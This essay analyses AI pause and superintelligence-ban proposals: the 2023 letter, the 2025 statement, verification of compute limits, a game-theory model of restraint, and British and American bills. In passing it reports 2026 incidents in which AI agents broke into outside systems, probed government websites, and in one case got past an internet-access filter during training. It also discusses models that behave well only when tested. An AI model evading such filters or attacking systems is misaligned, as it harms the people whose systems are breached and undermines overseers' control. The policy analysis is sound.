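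Bengio can answer some of these questions. The fourth does not apply to him, because GPT-4's abilities had alarmed him. His answer to the first changed. In spring 2023 he emphasised misuse, which is also a danger of printing presses and radio, so Aaronson's comparison was awkward for him then. His 2024 argument concerns entities that, unlike printing presses, are smarter than people and have goals of their own. The letter was weak on the second and third questions, since it gave no reason for six months beyond the need for time and set no test for resuming.

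The 2025 statement is better on all four points. It applies only to superintelligence, which is much less like earlier inventions, and people can sign it without believing that today's chatbots are dangerous. It sets no arbitrary period, and it states the conditions that must be met before work could resume. It would be harder to tell whether those conditions had been met.

### Too little, not too much

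Aaronson thought that one group, the followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, could answer all of his questions consistently, although he did not agree with them. Yudkowsky is a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On this view, AI is unlike other technologies because it could become to people what people are to orangutans, and scaling is safe only when researchers understand a system well enough to explain mathematically why it won't do anything bad.

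Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for far too little. In a Time article, which Aaronson summarises, he called for AI scaling to stop entirely until researchers had solved alignment. He wanted governments to enforce the shutdown with military strikes on data centres if necessary, and to treat it as more important than preventing nuclear war. He wrote of a parent's grief at the thought that a daughter who had just lost her first tooth would not get to grow up, and he thought that when people were saying such things in private, the time for "playing political chess about a six-month moratorium" was over.

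Aaronson replied that he too had young children, but that the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to their deaths had too many gaps. He could just as easily imagine a story in which GPT-5 saved the world, and he did not see why the first was a thousand times more likely. As one of Aaronson's readers pointed out, Yudkowsky's case does not depend on such odds, because an even chance of extinction would be enough. The chance would still have to be high to justify the risk of nuclear war that Yudkowsky was prepared to take.

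Bengio's defence of small steps does little to answer someone who expects a single failure to be final. In 2024 he also conceded much of Yudkowsky's principle. He wrote that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could avoid any experiment, anywhere, with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AI of human-level ability. He did not propose this as a policy, because people, companies and countries all have their own interests. Hinton's complaint that a pause was unrealistic applies even more strongly to a worldwide shutdown backed by air strikes.

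The 2025 statement drops the time limit and makes safety a condition of resuming, as Yudkowsky had wanted. But if nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, companies that kept training larger models could build one by accident. Yudkowsky wanted them to stop well before that point. Bengio's 2026 call to halt the advance towards more capable systems is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to the statement Bengio had signed a year earlier, though he has not called for bombing data centres.

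## Can frontier AI development be stopped?

Hinton objected to the 2023 letter mainly because he didn't expect AI development to stop. He thought companies and countries would carry on because their rivals would, that nobody could detect secret research, and that AI was too useful to give up. Events since then provide evidence on all three points, but it is less direct than it could be because nobody has yet tried to organise the kind of halt he called unrealistic.

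### After the 2023 letter

No laboratory announced the pause the signatories had asked for, and no government imposed the moratorium they wanted if the laboratories refused. The Decoder concluded in October 2025 that the letter had made no difference to the pace of the industry. That is hard to prove, since nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without the letter, but there was no obvious slowdown in 2023.

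Within two weeks of the letter, one signatory, Elon Musk, had reportedly bought some 10,000 graphics processors for a generative AI project at Twitter (Meyer, 2023, *China’s strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*). Meyer pointed out that this did not necessarily make Musk a hypocrite, because the letter covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the project might not produce one.

OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to interpret. Sam Altman said the company was not training a successor to GPT-4 in April 2023. If that was true, nobody outside OpenAI could have distinguished it from a pause. This is why the letter called for a public and verifiable pause, and why a company's private decision to wait does little to reassure its competitors.

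The outcome supports Hinton's view that companies would not stop voluntarily. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments could have made them stop, because no government tried. Bengio soon turned to government action. In October 2023, just before the first global summit on AI safety, he signed an open letter calling for an international treaty, according to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). The signatories wanted global limits on the computation used to train any model, a joint AI safety laboratory modeled on CERN, and a commission similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor compliance. Unlike the pause letter, the plan included a measurable threshold and a body to enforce it.

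Similar appeals followed. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 scientists asked each government to set up an authority that could respond to AI incidents within its borders. They wanted these authorities to cooperate and, in the long term, a new international body. A year later Bengio and Hinton both signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, timed for the United Nations General Assembly. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged that the call was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition, whereas Hinton had argued in 2023 that the obstacle was China.

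### China

Others shared Hinton's view. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that a pause would only benefit China. Two days after the letter reached the press, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that China would be unlikely to agree to a pause or to follow through if it did, and that compliance would be very difficult to check in any case (Garver, 2023, *Call for Pause in AI Development May Fall on Deaf Ears*).

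On 11 April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Companies would have to submit their systems for a security assessment before offering them to the public. Output would have to reflect "the core values of socialism" and could not undermine national unity or contain false information, and training data could not be discriminatory or infringe intellectual property. Shares in Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime fell that day. Meyer concluded that the China threat was not "such a solid argument" against a pause in the West. He argued that Beijing was restraining its own companies and that Western sanctions were already limiting their access to powerful chips.

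This is a good reply to the claim that the Chinese government puts the race with America above everything else, but a weaker reply to Hinton, who was talking about development. The rules govern what a chatbot may tell the Chinese public. A company could have trained a model far more powerful than GPT-4 and complied with all of them, as long as it kept the model private or restricted what it said. The final version, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, explicitly exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Meyer himself noted that the draft rules were more or less the ones the Communist Party already applied to the internet. The rules are evidence that Beijing will sacrifice some speed for political control, but it is not obvious that it would do the same for safety.

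China's more recent diplomacy is also ambiguous. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation", and representatives of 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization in the city, DW reported. Xi mostly described cooperation to give developing countries access to AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Fortune (2026) that the new body was China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework for AI supply chains among allies. An organisation meant to spread AI is of little use for halting its development, though governments could discuss a halt there.

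There were also reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open-source models. A contributor to *Forum*, a collection of comments on the conference from Stanford University's DigiChina project, found it unclear whether this came from real concern about AI alignment or from fear of leaking know-how. The motive matters because a government worried about alignment might want a joint halt, while one worried about leaks wants to keep its lead.

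Hinton's claim that "people in China wouldn't" stop if Americans did has never been tested, because the United States has neither stopped nor offered to. Drexel's prediction may well be right, but there is no record of Chinese refusals to support it.

### What an inspector could check

Hinton told CNN in 2023 that it was "very hard to verify" whether people were working on AI. If he meant research in general, he was clearly right, because a researcher can test a small idea on an ordinary computer. The 2023 letter concerned the largest training runs, which are much harder to hide.

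To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors would need to find only large concentrations of specialised chips, which few companies make. As a rough example, suppose that an agreement forbids runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, and that an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the limit would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. To finish it in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 chips and the electricity and cooling to run them. With 1,000 chips, which would be easier to hide, the run would take almost eight years.

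Inspectors would need to know how chips are used as well as where they are, because the chips that train models also run finished ones for customers, which an agreement might allow. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network weights held in the chip's memory. The company would keep enough records of each training run to prove to an inspector how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. In principle, the inspector could check the size of a training run without learning the company's trade secrets.

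This could fail in several ways. It would require new technical methods and the cooperation of chipmakers, and it does nothing about chips whose whereabouts are already unknown. A computation limit would also miss some dangerous systems. Drexel pointed out in 2023 that much smaller models could help people develop pathogens.

A bigger problem for a long halt is that training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, after five years the forbidden run above would need only 1,000 chips to finish in 90 days. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually they would be looking for a cluster small enough to fit in an ordinary building. On verification alone, Hinton's objection is therefore weaker against the six-month pause he was discussing than against the prohibition he later endorsed, which might last for decades.

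His comparison with nuclear testing is still persuasive. Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear test, but checking chips requires inspectors or tamper-proof equipment inside a rival's data centres, some of which belong to its armed forces. Hinton objected in 2025 that no country would let inspectors see everything. That is a political problem, and better equipment would solve only part of it. It may be possible to design an inspection that reveals only the size of training runs, but governments would still have to believe that it reveals nothing else.

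### Two states and a shared danger

In a 2023 CNN interview, Hinton said that China would not stop and that checking was hard, but he also made an argument that seems to conflict with those claims. He compared an AI takeover to nuclear war, which everybody would lose. According to BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* (2023), he concluded that Washington and Beijing ought to be able to agree on ways to prevent a takeover. Brown reported that he repeated the point at the EmTech Digital conference that week, calling it reasonable to expect everyone to cooperate on stopping AI from taking over.

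A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how far a shared danger can lead two rivals to hold back. Two states each decide whether to build a dangerous new AI system. If only one builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build, neither gets ahead. If either builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each state also loses 100. The table shows one state's expected result, depending on its rival's choice.

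| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0 | −10 − 100*p* |
| **Build** | 10 − 100*p* | −100*p* |

If the rival builds, the state does better by building too, whatever *p* is, because it faces the risk of catastrophe either way and building keeps it from falling behind. If the rival refrains, building brings 10 − 100*p* and refraining brings 0, so building is better only when *p* is below 0.1. Below that level, each state does better by building regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the states' shared interest in refraining is not enough to stop them from building.

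Above 0.1, mutual restraint becomes stable, because a state that is sure its rival will refrain does best to refrain as well. But mutual building is stable too, since a state that expects its rival to build will still want to build.

How much trust does restraint take? Say a state believes that its rival will refrain with probability *q*. Leaving the catastrophe aside, refraining always leaves it 10 worse off than building would. Refraining prevents the catastrophe only if the rival refrains as well, so it is worth doing when

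100*pq* > 10, or *pq* > 0.1.

If *p* is 0.2, the state must think its rival is more likely than not to hold back, and if *p* is barely above 0.1, it must be almost certain. Verification reduces the trust required. If a state has a probability *d* of discovering a cheat in time to catch up, the average gain from cheating and the average loss from being cheated both fall to 10(1 − *d*), and the condition becomes 100*pq* > 10(1 − *d*). With *p* at 0.2 and an even chance of detection, the state only needs to think that the probability of its rival holding back, *q*, is above a quarter.

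Hinton's two remarks to CNN are therefore compatible. The states share an interest in restraint at any value of *p* above zero, since 0 is better than −100*p*. Whether they can act on it depends on how large they think the danger is and how well they can check on each other. Hinton concluded that nobody would stop because checking is difficult. He may have been too quick to do so, since even unreliable inspection helps. But he was right that a shared danger does not by itself produce an agreement.

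The example also shows why disagreement about the size of the risk matters in practice. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction was "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton replied that he was not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison explains why a 10% risk should worry people, but passengers can avoid the risk by staying off the bus, while a country that refrains from building is still in danger if its rival builds. If one government accepts Hinton's estimate and the other agrees with Huang, the second will build, and the first will then have little reason not to.

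Hinton mostly uses the shared danger to argue for sharing research. In October 2026, in a Guardian interview reported by UDN's *川普把AI改名「超級智慧」 辛頓：證明他對AI幾乎一無所知*, he argued that countries could only gain by telling one another what they had learned about making AI benevolent, because no country wants AI to get out of control anywhere else. In the example, such research lowers *p* for both sides and requires no trust. The drawback is that if it cut *p* from 0.2 to 0.05, two states that had been refraining from building would each be tempted to build. But if both were going to build anyway, as Hinton expects, the expected loss to each would fall from 20 to 5.

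Real governments differ from this example because they decide more than once, there are more than two of them, and they disagree internally. A six-month pause would also put less at stake than the example does, because falling six months behind might matter very little, though such a short pause would also prevent less.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, companies stopped some of their training after their AI systems had broken into other people's computer systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the part of its reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic (2026) disclosed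 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as a web browser. AP linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

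These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of Hinton's view, that no company will stop anything while its rivals carry on. OpenAI was in a close race and accepted the delay. The pauses also show that a halt is technically simple, since a company can suspend a training run and restart it weeks later, losing little more than time.

They are much weaker evidence that all the companies could pause together. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only the activities that had gone wrong, and each had good commercial reasons to do so, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits or worse. A few weeks' delay does a company little harm if everyone expects it to be back soon. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September, only six days after restarting the large run it had held back. Each company also chose for itself what to stop and when it was safe to resume,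 so neither had to trust the other or let a competitor's inspectors in. A pause of the kind the 2023 letter described would have obliged companies with no incident of their own to stop as well, and to stay stopped while they could see money to be made.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to address that problem in an essay published on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he immediately committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its work comparable to that of its internal risk teams. He wanted the leading companies in democratic countries to agree on shared safety benchmarks and limits on the speed of progress, and sought coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that an agreement among companies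 would need government help, including waivers of competition law, which normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

The step Amodei took alone does not in itself slow Anthropic down, though outside evaluators may find problems that cause a delay. The limits on speed he proposed would apply only when other companies accepted them too. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and mentioned that his company had already delayed a model over safety concerns. By the middle of September, the situation was roughly the one Hinton had described in 2023, except that executives now complained publicly about the race they were in.

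Hinton supported Amodei's call. He told ABC Radio in Australia that the warning was sensible. He also said there, and in The Times that month, that it would be foolish to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it. He put the odds only at well above 1% and well below 99%. In early 2024 he had called slowing down "not the main point", so his support was at least a change of emphasis, though not a prediction that the companies would slow down. Mediafax reported that in another Guardian interview that autumn, he said he believed Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understood the risks but would rather have the money. 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) adds that he did not trust Altman at all. Given that opinion of the executives, he could welcome a voluntary slowdown but would be unwise to rely on one.

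### Washington and Beijing

Companies that want a limit on everyone have to ask governments for it, and in September 2026 the American government was unwilling to impose one. President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. Later that month, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and AP reported.

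In September his administration did get Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a White House accord on safety measures. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* points out that the accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. Hinton compared self-regulation by AI companies to letting tobacco companies design the warnings on their own packets.

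The United States and China were nevertheless talking. After Trump visited Xi in May, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the development and governance of AI, according to Fortune. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Hinton's argument from shared interest would lead one to expect something like this, because each government wants to know quickly if the other's systems have escaped, and neither has to give up anything to find out. Such a channel might also build some of the trust that a halt would need.

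But it limits nothing, and Trump's public statements work against it. In the example above, a state's willingness to refrain depends on *q*, its estimate of the chance that its rival will refrain too. Trump's announcement that he will never slow AI development brings China's estimate close to zero. A Chinese official who feared losing control of AI could then use Hinton's 2023 argument almost word for word, with the countries reversed. In 2026, the premise about rival states was therefore true at least of the United States, which Hinton had imagined in 2023 as the side that might stop, though the American refusal doesn't prove that China would have agreed to a halt.

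However, a government's refusal can change faster than the technology can. Hinton told the Guardian that a serious AI disaster might bring people to their senses. When asked whom he meant, he said the leaders of the world, "except Trump", according to 444.hu.

### The October letter

On 13 October 2026, Hinton and Bengio signed another open letter, along with Stuart Russell and hundreds of other scientists. The letter had 463 signatories from 34 countries, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that worries about models breaking out during tests had directly prompted the letter (*400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*, 2026).

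The signatories did not ask anyone to stop training AI. They made three main requests, all about models capable of carrying out cyberattacks:

- Organisations that develop, test or deploy such models should immediately adopt highly reliable containment, and at first should "default to air gapping", which means cutting the models off from outside networks.
- Governments and experts should establish an international body to set standards for alignment and for safer ways of giving models access to the internet.
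- Companies should report failures of containment to this body, which would keep a record of them and eventually make it public.

This request is much easier to grant than a pause. A company that isolates its models during testing can keep making them more capable, though it may work more slowly, because agents meant to use the internet are harder to train and test without it. A careless rival would save that time, so competition still matters, but the company gives up less than it would by pausing. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. The signatories partly agreed about the engineering. They called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, and wrote that stronger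 isolation could have prevented them. People can support better containment without agreeing on what the failures imply about superintelligence.

A register of failures would also be hard to verify, because it depends on companies noticing what their systems have done and then admitting it. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The signatories called for independent oversight and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

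Governments gave the proposal a mixed reception. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a separate idea for an international council on technological stability. CNA reports that two days before the letter appeared, the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. Inspectors would need that kind of access, and much more, to verify a halt, yet the United States had been withholding it from one of its closest allies.

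## Can a ban on superintelligence be defined and lifted?

Even with full access to a data centre, an inspector would have to know what to look for. The 2025 statement offers little help, because it calls for a ban on a kind of system that did not yet exist and sets two conditions for lifting the ban that nobody has the job of judging. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States announced bills to ban superintelligence, and both groups had to define more precisely what they meant to ban.

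### What counts as superintelligence

In the preamble to the statement, the Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin, in the press release, says "most". Suppose a company builds a system that beats every living person at 80 out of 100 representative tasks, including mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis, but does worse than an ordinary adult at the other 20, such as learning a trade on the job or keeping a long project on course. The ban would prohibit developing this system under the press release's definition but not under the preamble's. Whether the ban applies also depends on who draws up the list of tasks, because programming could count as one task or as fifty.

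Neither definition measures danger directly. A system that excelled at hacking, persuasion and making money might do enormous harm while failing half the tasks on the list. The British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, therefore drops tasks altogether. It defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI's earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, takes a similar approach and mentions systems that can "escape human oversight".

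*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines the two approaches. According to their summary, it would ban any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". It would also ban any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

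| Text | Would it cover the system that wins at 80 tasks out of 100? |
|---|---|
| Preamble to the 2025 statement | No |
| Press release for the statement | Yes |
| American bill (summary) | Yes |
| British bill (ControlAI's draft) | Only if it could overpower or evade the state |

Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a much lower standard than surpassing everyone at nearly everything, and some models on sale arguably meet the lower standard. Dnes.bg reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of GPT-6 Astra that it was not unreasonable to feel that the age of human-level AI had arrived. But Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the bill's sponsors giving a different definition, in which a system must exceed people across "most domains". An American company would need to know which definition was the law to tell whether its current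 products were legal.

According to Common Dreams, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would from now on use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. A ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on AI to an official who followed that instruction.

In the Townhall column *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) argued against a ban on the grounds that "no technical, scientific or legal definition" exists for deciding when a model has become superintelligent. A House of Lords answer in January, reported in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), similarly said that the definition is still under debate, as is whether superintelligence is achievable at all. There is no agreed definition, but legislators regularly define things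 that scholars still argue about, such as terrorism, and a legal definition only has to sort cases well enough for a court to use it. The difficulty with superintelligence is more about timing.

### Acting before anyone knows the result

A ban on developing superintelligence has to stop a project before it succeeds, when there is no finished model to test. Regulators would have to act on a forecast of what a training run will produce, because proof that a system is superintelligent would come too late.

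The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, who signed the statement and usually publishes as Zvi, offered a sensible reading of it. If an action has "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause" of superintelligence, nobody should be allowed to take it under anything like present conditions. That is much easier to apply than the bare word "development", but somebody still has to decide what "substantial" means. Suppose a regulator permits any training run with less than a 1% chance of producing a superintelligence. If companies carry out ten runs just below the limit, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one produces a superintelligence is

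1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

The total risk is about 39% after 50 runs. Even a regulator who judged every run correctly would probably fail eventually, so they would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each run.

The 2023 letter avoided most of this because it named a model that existed. Anybody could test GPT-4, and a company planning a much larger training run could be fairly sure that the letter applied to it. But the letter would also have stopped a lot of harmless work. Zvi called it "absolutely, 100% a call for a widespread regime of prior restraint" and said he had declined to sign it. He thought the 2025 statement would barely affect AI development for the next few years if its critics were right that superintelligence was further off than that. That makes the statement easier to sign, but companies could also keep approaching the limit without anyone knowing where it was.

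### The British bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill deals with the threshold problem by regulating what it calls precursors, the steps that lead to superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The draft that ControlAI wrote for him may differ in places from the version he introduced, but its definition of superintelligence is practically identical to the one that Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes from the bill.

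It names these precursors:

- **Resources**, meaning measurable inputs. The home secretary would have to include computing power. Designated suppliers would keep records of who bought it, how much and, if they knew, for what purpose.
- **Skills**, meaning abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction.
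- **Accelerants**, meaning goals that would make superintelligence much easier to reach. The draft names one, which is AI that does AI research largely by itself.

Developing a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly would be a crime, as would working on an accelerant. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. On conviction, courts would have to order the model's weights and all copies to be forfeited and destroyed.

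The ban would rely mainly on its rules about skills. Activities "designed to produce a material improvement" in one of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence. An improvement is material if a relevant expert would consider it a meaningful increase in what the system can do. The expert would still have to make a judgement, but a tester can compare how well this year's model and last year's break into a test network, while nobody can measure how far either is from superintelligence. If a company made such an improvement, the law would presume that there had been a substantial risk, and a court would then ask whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead.

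This makes the bill much broader than its title. Suppose a security firm trains a model to break into its clients' networks to find weaknesses they can repair. A model that gets better at this unaided also gets better at breaking into networks without permission. On a plain reading, the firm would be facilitating the development of superintelligence, and under the draft, intending some benefit is no defence. Raus's warning that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving altogether is an exaggeration even here, since a company could still improve weather forecasts or protein models. But the warning is more plausible for general-purpose models, because persuading people, earning money and finding flaws in software are difficult to separate from general competence. The drafters recognised this, and would require developers to identify and manage harmless abilities that might carry over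 into the listed skills.

The draft addresses some of Hinton's and Bengio's complaints about other rules. Hinton objected that governments regulate companies but exempt their own armies. This ban would bind the Crown, including the armed forces and intelligence services. Bengio worries about systems that behave well when they recognise a test. Inspectors could examine a model without the company watching and forbid the company to keep the results. This would stop the company from training its next model to pass, but a model could still detect that it was being tested.

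A minister could also order a company to stop an activity when one of the listed skills approached a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no rule. The order would last at most six months, and the minister could renew it only after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament reasons. This power is closer to the 2023 letter than to the 2025 statement, since it would halt work on an identifiable model for a fixed time.

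The law would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. Otherwise, it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though they had the kind of skill on the list. The law would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide treaty. In the current draft, the penalty for ignoring the required precautions cites the wrong subsection. It refers to the one on when the minister must review an assessment, instead of the one that creates the offence.

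The draft has no conditions for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to change the law. A company that had solved the control problem to everyone's satisfaction would still be committing a crime, because following a safety code is no defence and a court would disregard precautions meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods". That is a reason to ban it until the methods change, but the bill he introduced has no such limit.

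The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so it would ban the kind Hinton plans for, which could take over but does not want to. The definition leaves one exception, perhaps unintentionally. Bengio has asked for systems "fundamentally incapable" of harming people, and a brilliant scientific system that really could not evade or overpower the authorities would fall outside the definition. Work on it would be legal as long as the work did not improve one of the listed skills or automate AI research.

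Hinton's support for the bill is less definite than the headlines suggest. In remarks to The Times that accompanied the bill's publication, he objected to developing superintelligence now, without a scientific consensus on safety. That is an argument for a conditional ban, and the remarks that Dnes.bg quotes do not mention the bill's precursors or penalties. Stuart Russell is more explicit in the same report, where he argues that legislation to prohibit superintelligence is necessary and accuses companies of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity for private gain.

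The bill is very unlikely to pass. The government said the bill was not the "right approach", though it was looking at narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel introduced the bill under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to make the case. Bills without government support are usually a way to raise awareness (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*). ControlAI claims that more than 130 members of both houses support its general call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but that call is much easier to agree with than this bill.

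### Is it fair to ask for a ban without a plan?

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, made the best-known attack on the 2025 statement when it appeared, saying that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". As Zvi summarises the argument, only global coordination could prevent superintelligence once it became technically possible, and an organisation strong enough to do that would have essentially unchecked power. Ball thought this would be worse than what the signatories feared.

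The British bill supports the first part of Ball's argument. Thousands of people signed a one-sentence statement, and it is hard to believe that all of them would have endorsed the bill's provisions for life imprisonment and compulsory destruction of models. The bill is weaker evidence for the second part, because its powers, though large, belong to a home secretary who answers to Parliament and the courts. Ball could reply that a British law wouldn't stop anyone in California or Shenzhen, and that the frightening powers would come with the treaty. The draft doesn't settle this, because it says only that the treaty should include inspection and enforcement "adequate to provide a reasonable degree of assurance".

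The blogger Scott Alexander defended calling for a ban before planning how it would work. He argued that people often agree on a value before they agree on a policy, and that they can work out the details once everybody knows the value is widely shared. He also asked why the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Another of Ball's critics pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a central power.

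Max Tegmark argued that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. They continued the argument in a debate hosted by Liron Shapira in November 2025.

Tegmark's example justifies the statement better than it justifies a law. A factory inspector who was unsure about a boy of fifteen could still recognise a child of seven at a loom, so clear cases already existed while Parliament argued about the doubtful ones. With superintelligence, the doubtful cases come first, and by the time a system is clearly superintelligent it may be too late to enforce a ban. Campaigners can reasonably demand a ban they cannot yet define, but enforcing it would depend more on the definition than enforcing child labour laws did.

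Raus proposed enforcing existing laws instead. If an AI system hacks a network or commits fraud, he wrote, the authorities should apply the laws against hacking and fraud, and legislators can add narrow rules where those fall short. This avoids defining superintelligence. But those laws mostly work by punishing people afterwards, which is little help against an irreversible loss of control. They also often depend on what a person intended, so it isn't obvious whom a prosecutor should charge when a swarm of agents breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack.

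Ball surprised his opponents by saying that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written "we shouldn't do this ever". He was worried about a ban "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, had assumed that this condition was a concession to people like Ball. But Ball's reaction makes some sense, because people can hold "never" as a moral position without anybody administering it, while a conditional ban requires somebody to decide what counts as proof and which experiments researchers may do to obtain it.

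### Who decides that there is a consensus?

The signatories asked for "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", which is in one respect a harder test than proof. Scientists might agree that somebody could build a superintelligence safely and still doubt that the companies competing to build one would do so. To satisfy the condition as written, they would have to predict how developers will behave as well as what their methods can do.

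Yann LeCun could not block such a consensus alone, because "broad" does not mean unanimous. He would also be more likely to help lift the ban than to prolong it. He expects the design that eventually reaches human level to be easy to control, so he could vouch for it as soon as he thought somebody had found it. Because the ban would already be in force, the experts who could delay a change would be those who doubt the safety of superintelligence, such as Hinton and Bengio, rather than those who doubt the danger, as in most arguments about regulation.

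Even an honest survey might not settle whether scientists agree. Suppose that 100 experts assess a proposed system, and that 70 put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 30 put it at 20%. A chairman who counts heads could announce that a large majority considers it fairly safe. One who averages the estimates gets

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%,

which few people would accept for a risk of extinction. The condition does not specify how much agreement is enough, how small the risk must be, or who counts as a scientist. The last of these is awkward because many of the people who know most about the newest systems own shares in the companies that build them. Zvi does not think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and expects people to settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, so somebody will have to choose that level.

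Sanders and Casar would set up a federal agency advised by a board of independent AI experts. The agency would enforce the ban on superintelligence, but their summary gives it no power to lift the ban. Only their separate pause on advanced AI would end, once the agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models.

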